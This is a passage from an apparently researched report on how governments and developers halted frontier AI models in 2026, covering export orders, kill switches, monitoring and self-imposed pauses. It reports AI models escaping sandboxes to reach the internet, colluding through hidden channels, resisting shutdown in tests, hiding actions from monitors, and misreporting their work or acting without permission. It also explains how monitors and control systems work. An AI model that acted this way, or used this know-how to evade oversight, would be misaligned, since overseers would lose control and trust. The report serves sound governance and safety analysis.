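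Testers miss things, so reversing a decision on new evidence can be reasonable. But the department did not publish the evidence behind its reversal, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the evening of June 12. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it could dispute that report without being sure it was the right one.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem, what would justify lifting the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

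At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No other departments had conducted a review, and he said none was required. His answers don't show what CAISI had found by June 12. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

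Secrecy about the vulnerability made it impossible to rule out a political motive, though keeping a live vulnerability secret can be sensible. The administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models and had named it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by writing that events kept proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The administration told the Financial Times that the order was unrelated to that dispute. Officials also said that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why OpenAI's models stayed available. That is a fair reason to treat a jailbreak of a Mythos-level model more severely, but only if the jailbreak gives access to Mythos-level skills.

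### The repair and the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse two days later, and they cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards, and the eventual fix was much more modest.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it does not measure how well the safeguards would hold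 against a new one.

Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," Lutnick wrote, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the organisations that could use it without a licence, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the list was American, so cyber defenders in allied countries still had no access. Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, remained restricted.

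On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the two models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed widening that group.

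Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict favours Anthropic, and the public has only the company's account of it. It is reassuring about the repaired model, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, the order to halt needed some other justification, such as a particularly dangerous gap in them.

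Lutnick listed three commitments that Anthropic made in return for the lifting of the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power and dedicated staff for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

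Perez sees the staged return as a kind of structured reopening that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. The order was sensible, with trusted users coming first and the general public getting the model back after a repair and a government test. But the department never published the test that Anthropic had to pass. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define these conditions or offer notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other developers could learn from the episode that a targeted classifier and close cooperation may be enough to restore access, but not how effective the classifier has to be.

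### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in the same weeks without being ordered to. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release. No one had reported a failed safeguard, and a source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

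On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-cleared customers (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it publicly on July 9.

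The legal basis was weak but uncontroversial. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. Perez notes that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. The agreements let the government examine models early, but a developer that ignores the government's advice breaks no law.

It is harder to say how voluntary the delay was. After reports that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do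 not follow the voluntary route. That sounds like a threat, although OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic.

| Decision | Who made it | What the government published | The developer's chance to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Lutnick, after White House talks | No technical evidence | Phone calls the same day, without written evidence |
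| Return Mythos 5 to listed organisations, June 26 | Lutnick | His finding that safeguards were appropriate | Two weeks of talks |
| Lift the controls, June 30 | Lutnick, citing BIS | A reference to BIS's evaluation | Further talks |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to a preview, June 26 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | No technical evidence | Talks before the launch |
| Release GPT-5.6, July 9 | OpenAI, after CAISI's tests | No test results | Meetings during the tests |

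The request did less damage than the order because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. But it was even harder to challenge, because customers left off OpenAI's preview list had no order comparable to Lutnick's letter, which Legion LegalTech could ask a court to strike down.

### A useful proof or an arbitrary act

Some people who want stronger controls on AI found the order encouraging. The Center for AI Safety reasoned that a government willing to block a model for its hacking skills could also stop companies from fully automating AI development. Mowshowitz considered the jailbreak claim nonsense but still believed the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline. He thought Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked and argued afterwards, because a future request may be justified. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to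 block dangerous models.

The episode shows that the US government can get a leading developer to switch off its best product within hours. It worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, could not separate the users the order covered from the rest, and chose not to contest the order. A similar order would not have stopped people from running copies of an open-weight model, and Anthropic's American staff could still have used both models internally.

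Critics object mainly to how the government used its power. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of a licensing system because the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export control was badly suited to the purpose because it kept the models from allies who needed them for cyber defence. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

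The suspension could also discourage auditing. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness to the developer, as outside testers should. If a modest finding can lead to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a product within days, developers have a reason to let fewer testers in, and testers have a reason not to report borderline results.

The critics have the better argument about this order, at least on the evidence made public so far. A halt with a 14-day limit would have been easier to defend, because the department would have had to justify an extension by June 26. Fable 5's users would have got the model back five days sooner or been told why they could not have it.

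## Carrying out a halt

Anthropic needed more than four and a half hours to carry out Lutnick's order in June, even on servers it controlled. A developer can stop faster if it has decided beforehand what to switch off, who may do it and what customers will use instead. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for this, based on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. It covers models that customers reach through a developer's own servers, and its measures range from blocking one user to destroying the model's files.

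### Eight measures, from mildest to strongest

O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on models already in public use. A full list of measures also has to cover internal use, training and the model weights. The speeds below are rough estimates of how quickly a developer could carry out each measure if it had already built and rehearsed it.

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | What it leaves running | Whom it harms |
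|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Minutes for one account, longer to sort all users | Easy | The full model, for everyone still allowed in | Blocked users, some of them innocent |
| Disable tools, such as web browsing | Minutes to hours | Easy | The model's answers, which people can still act on | Customers whose products need the tool |
| Block a type of request | Hours with an existing filter, weeks if it needs a new one | Easy | All other requests, and any the filter misses | People with legitimate requests of that type |
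| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to hours if it is ready to run | Easy | The earlier model, with its own flaws | Customers who rely on the newer model's abilities |
| Stop the service | Minutes to hours | Easy technically, but customers may have left | Internal use, training and customers' own programs | All customers and the people they serve |
| Stop internal use | Minutes to hours | Fairly easy, but each job may need checking | The public service and partners' copies | The developer's staff, including safety researchers |
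| Stop training | Seconds to hours | Easy from a recently saved version | Earlier versions and models already in use | The developer, through delay and idle chips |
| Secure the weights | Hours to weeks | Easy if locked away, impossible if every copy is gone | Copies outside the developer's control | Partners and researchers who lose access |

A weaker measure is sometimes more useful than a stronger one. In the water-plant case, blocking accounts would achieve little, because nobody has misused the jailbreak yet and an attacker could open a new account. A cap on prompts per hour can slow a disinformation campaign, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who needs only a few prompts because four attempts in five succeed. A filter on requests about industrial controllers would work much better, though it would also block engineers who maintain those controllers. Returning to an earlier model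 would help only if that model resisted the same 60 attempts.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining measures. The developer could apply the filter to the public and let approved utilities keep the full model. But in one of their invented scenarios, a company cuts off approved customers too, because attackers could break into their accounts.

Even a mild measure can break a product. If a developer reduces the amount of text a model can process at once, any application that sends longer prompts will fail. Stopping the whole service does more damage, and the harm grows as more businesses build on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could depend on them.

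Hospitals and other critical customers need a fallback when a model is halted, which may be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require these fallbacks and let the developer restrict a model in an emergency. They also suggest exempting such emergencies from guarantees of continuous service, since a developer that owes penalties for every hour offline has a reason to bring a dangerous model back early.

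Internal halts can be selective too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each job before letting it resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments, which makes sense because a halt that also stops safety researchers can delay the repair.

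To secure the weights, the developer has to withdraw staff and partner access, look for unauthorised copies and put the remaining copies in secure storage. Deleting the weights would not remove any stolen copies, and investigators may need the weights to find out what made the system unsafe.

### Who may stop the model

A halt can stall because the person who sees the danger has to wait for someone senior to approve it. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how a company should divide the authority to order a halt, but they point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

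In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. When customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. The head of the night security team then shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, because the written response plan allows it.

Automatic limits are useful when software fails faster than people can react. In 2012 a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in less than an hour. But frequent false alarms disrupt customers, and staff learn to ignore warnings. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutting the model down.

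Whoever receives a stop order has to check that it is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. Some models have also interfered with shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests, so the model should not have access to the controls that enforce a stop.

### Six places to stop an agent

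An agent combines a model with a separate program that sends it requests, reads its replies and carries them out through accounts at other services. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt this process.

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to buy supplies. By the time an official notices a fault, the agent has ordered the wrong chemicals for a water plant, emailed three suppliers and scheduled a payment for midnight.

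1. **The model.** The developer can stop it from producing new output, but the city's program may still carry out instructions it has already received.
2. **The connections to tools and services.** The city can cut the agent's access to the bank. The program may try again or find another route.
3. **The program's server.** The city or its cloud provider can shut this down, but the program can start again elsewhere. The model remains available to everyone else.
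4. **The model's servers.** The developer can stop them from answering requests. The city's program keeps running, and so do any tool requests it has already sent.
5. **The computing hardware.** A chip maker or regulator may be able to withhold processors. Export controls, however, govern who can acquire chips and not what the chips do afterwards.
6. **The power supply.** A utility or data centre can cut the electricity. This may corrupt the logs, and it does not affect systems elsewhere.

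None of these six stops cancels the chemical order or retrieves the emails, so somebody has to call the suppliers and the bank. If the bank has already accepted the payment instruction, the money will leave at midnight even if every computer running the agent is off.

The order of the steps matters too. Perez compares an agent with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent. The city should probably block further payments and copy the logs before it shuts down the program. It can then work through the remaining orders and messages.

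In this example, the city, the developer and the cloud provider each control part of the system, and none can stop all of it. Perez found no law that requires such firms to cooperate in a stop. Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but none could force another to act.

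The list of six sites is also incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to disrupt the attack.

### OpenAI's alerts and Control Room

OpenAI has published more detail than most developers about how it stops its own research. In the monitoring system it described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (small unit of text) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

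OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it calls for a pause when the teams are unsure. But the two periods together could allow an agent to run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Knight Capital's software lost $440 million in less time than that.

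OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, although this varies a lot between jobs. The requirement covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it covers all use with tools.

In September, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run continued for about five times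 as long as the August rule allowed.

On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

- A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, it must be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
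- Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
- To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. Control Room records the job as terminated and denies its later requests.

Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model because it temporarily stores authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. The delay is measured from when Control Room receives the order, so it excludes the time it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, another model monitors frontier training runs and can send the stop order itself. This could save the half hour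 of human deliberation.

Control Room's main strength is probably that it stops jobs at the inference engines instead of relying on each researcher's code to carry out a shutdown instruction. Research code changes constantly, whereas every job has to go through the same few engines. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. The Insider reported that this rule already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest. The drawback is that a fault in this one service can stop research.

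In Perez's terms, Control Room acts on the model and its servers. The research program may keep running after the stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it can't get more output through the controlled engines. It could still finish a file transfer it had already begun. OpenAI's public services have separate takedown systems. OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often the tool has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms.

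### Stopping the computers underneath

If a developer cannot or will not stop a model, the company that owns the computers it runs on may be able to. A cloud provider can close an account, shut down rented servers and stop selling access to a model it hosts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most large AI deployments ran on clusters owned by cloud providers.

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents, because it bills for them, but it may not know which model is running or for what purpose. O'Brien and colleagues propose that providers check the identity of large customers, such as new ones who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. They also propose a direct line between providers and law enforcement. Investigators would still have to trace an incident to the right provider, and the customer could move to another provider or use its own data centre.

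If a provider cut off a frontier developer's whole account, it would stop harmless products along with the dangerous one, and perhaps the monitoring systems that run on the same machines. The provider and the developer should therefore agree in advance which servers support which activities.

Perez cites proposals for a security module inside each chip that would let the chip run only while it held a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the authority would order a halt by not renewing it. Chips would keep running until their current licences expired, so one with a new seven-day licence could run for another week. Chips already sold without the module would be unaffected.

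These licences are only a proposal. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for real-time kill switches built into AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He argued that software safeguards are designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath them is secure.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what governments would need for a coordinated halt across many developers and countries. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that governments would first have to know where the advanced chips are, because nobody can inspect or switch off a data centre they haven't found, and would then need ways to restrict the training of new models and the further training or running of existing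 ones.

The paper grades each tool by its technological readiness. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing restrictions there get the highest grade, which means that no technical obstacle remains. Protecting weights against theft gets the middle grade because it still needs significant engineering. Controls built into chips, software controls on AI workloads and restrictions on consumer computers get the lowest grade, which is for tools that have no working prototypes.

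These grades are preliminary judgements and do not measure whether governments would agree to use the tools. Some tools are very intrusive, such as tracking leading researchers' locations, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. A regulator that wants one cooperative company to withdraw one model needs hardly any of these tools. They become relevant if a developer refuses, hides its computers or operates in a country that has not joined the halt.

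### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All measures that restrict users, requests or tools depend on requests reaching a computer that someone can control. A person who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can run the model without sending such a request, so the developer cannot delete or update that copy or see how people use it. That person can often remove the model's safeguards with further training.

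O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. The developer can still warn users and ask other websites to take down their copies. A cloud provider can shut down any copy it identifies on its servers. This may reduce large-scale use but would not stop private copies.

Future halts might be easier to carry out if developers designed models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest grade for readiness, and neither would affect copies already in circulation.

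Open release has benefits, including independent research into a model's risks, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives that allow much of this research without giving everyone the weights. Auditors have to examine an open model before its release for their findings to prevent harm. If the water-plant attack worked on a model that people had already downloaded, the best response would be to warn utilities and controller manufacturers so that they could protect the equipment.

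### A checklist for verifying a halt

Someone outside the team that ran the system should make these checks, because that team may overlook a copy or want to resume quickly.

- **The order:** Record who ordered the halt, when, on what authority and what it covers. Confirm the order through a separate channel.
- **The copies:** List every version of the model and everyone who can run it, including staff, partners and cloud providers.
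- **Access:** Send harmless test requests through each public, internal and partner route that should be closed. All of them should fail.
- **Computing use:** Compare chip use before and after the halt, and look for jobs that bypass the central controls. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider.
- **Unfinished actions:** Find scheduled payments, queued messages and programs that are still running. Cancel them or assign each to a named person.
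- **Completed actions:** List what the system has already changed, sent or bought, and tell the people affected.
- **Fallbacks:** Ask critical customers whether their replacement system actually works.
- **Records:** Keep the weights, logs, prompts, outputs, alerts and staff decisions. Copy anything that a power cut could destroy, and give one copy to someone who cannot alter the original.
- **Repeat:** Run the access and computing checks again the next day and after every software update, in case something has restarted.

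## Pauses that developers impose on themselves

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped parts of its own research without an order from anyone, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies have safety frameworks that set out when they will delay work, but several of these pauses did not result from those frameworks. No major developer's framework lets an outside auditor require a pause.

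### What three frameworks promise

The table compares the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

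| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | A model rated High or Critical for a tracked risk, such as cyberattacks, without sufficient safeguards | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" without an accepted safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
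| What has to wait | Development and release, as needed | Release at High; development as well at Critical | General release and, for some capabilities, large-scale internal use |
| If a rival goes ahead | The duty ends when Anthropic loses its lead, and never arises if a close rival has weak safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on certain conditions | Google DeepMind may make its own measures depend on what others adopt |

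Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a high trigger. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose Anthropic trained such a model while a competitor with weak safeguards was two months behind. Anthropic would not have to delay as the leader, because the competitor is close, or match the competitor's precautions, because there are hardly any. It could continue, but it would have to explain its reasoning in a public risk report. If the comparison with competitors played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, would have to approve that report.

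OpenAI's rival clause is harder to use. The company must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce that it is lowering its own safeguards, keep them stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The three rival clauses also weaken one another, since a single reckless company could give all three developers a reason to relax.

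This policy would not require Anthropic to delay anything because of the water-plant jailbreak. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tracks cyber risk, and a bypass that works four times in five is good evidence that a model's safeguards are insufficient. But OpenAI's own leaders would still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

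An external reviewer can criticise Anthropic's decisions but not block them. The company must get an external review of its risk report if the report covers a model above the automation threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on most reports.

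These promises may also be difficult to enforce in court. California and Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but both companies keep their legal commitments in documents separate from these promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet Californian and European requirements, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework covers released models and only some risks from internal ones. If OpenAI broke its promise to stop developing a Critical model, its lawyers could argue that the promise was never part of the framework covered by the law.

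### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without sufficient safeguards.

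On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge with the narrower duties in the table. It now promises only what it will do regardless of its competitors, and separates this from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main reason for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

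Anthropic admitted in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the pledge because of a problem it expected, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has gone ahead. The old pledge was also easier for outsiders to check, because they could ask whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the required safeguards existed. Now they have to judge whether Anthropic has a "significant lead" or a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, often without seeing the evidence.

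But version 2.2 of the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. A promise also isn't worth much if the company expects to break it. The new policy at least requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

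In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

The Hugging Face attack led to the first of OpenAI's pauses, which halted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. METR (2026) investigated the attack and confirmed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. This is good evidence that OpenAI had a reason to pause, but not that the pause was complete or the repairs adequate.

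On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this threshold roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

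OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra until it had stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had defined those requirements over the preceding weeks, so it was writing the standard and judging its own compliance at about the same time. It didn't publish an outside assessment of the standard or of its compliance.

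A Critical rating does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and it determined that both meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough.

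OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. The pause did not cover its public services or other kinds of training. The public learned of it on August 18, in the announcement that introduced the 30-minute rule for alerts. OpenAI did not say what standard its new defences had to meet before training resumed, and no outsider appears to have confirmed that they met it.

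OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company wanted to train and test smaller models first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the larger model would behave as intended. Such evidence is much harder to obtain than a software patch.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether or when it started this run. It may have been part of the frontier training that resumed on October 1. ITPro reported that METR agreed in November to carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's "largest reinforcement learning run". If this is the run OpenAI had held back, rather than a later one, METR may be able to establish what evidence persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

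### The September pause

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how the model reached an outside chatbot on September 20. The model's task was to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using biographical clues and a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the model guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and downloaded the benchmark's data from the stored copy to look for the answer. It then tested its network access. The ordinary route was closed, but the system that looks up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. The model used this system to send the chatbot a test question about the capital of France, and after getting the correct answer it sent 18 more. Four of them asked for ways to search or reach more of the web.

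The escape was modest, but it disproved part of OpenAI's safety case. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and the monitoring detected it. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models or, apparently, the public services.

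Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and to carry out further attacks on its own systems. It resumed training and internal use on October 1, after what it counts as an 11-day pause, although it decided on the wider stop only after shutting down the first run. It never restarted the model that had escaped, even though that model's training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

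In testing, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is weaker than finding that no route exists, because an agent might still get out with some effort, or get out and be caught.

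The public learned of the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review did not cover the September repairs, and no outside check of those repairs seems to have been published before training resumed.

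### GPT-6.1 Astra and the new reviews

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and sometimes acted without the user's permission.

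OpenAI stopped only the release, and Jain's statement did not rule out using the model inside the company. Outsiders could see that the model never went on sale, but they had to rely on OpenAI for the reason. The decision still reflects well on the company, because these faults are well short of a catastrophe and a less cautious company might have released the model with a warning.

OpenAI never lifted this halt and instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At release, it reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That looks like one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Because OpenAI made the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still be more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published pass mark for honesty, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard changed.

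The September events led to more formal rules. On September 28, while training was still paused, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Its guidelines include keeping records that nobody can alter, limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

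In November the company extended the idea in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. The first review is an improvement, because the July and September incidents both happened before release. However, a safety case can fail if its assumptions are wrong, and the September one failed because of a wrong assumption about the network that an outside tester might have checked in advance.

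The four outside evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November now have some chance to do so. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that the company could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

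### Anthropic's delays

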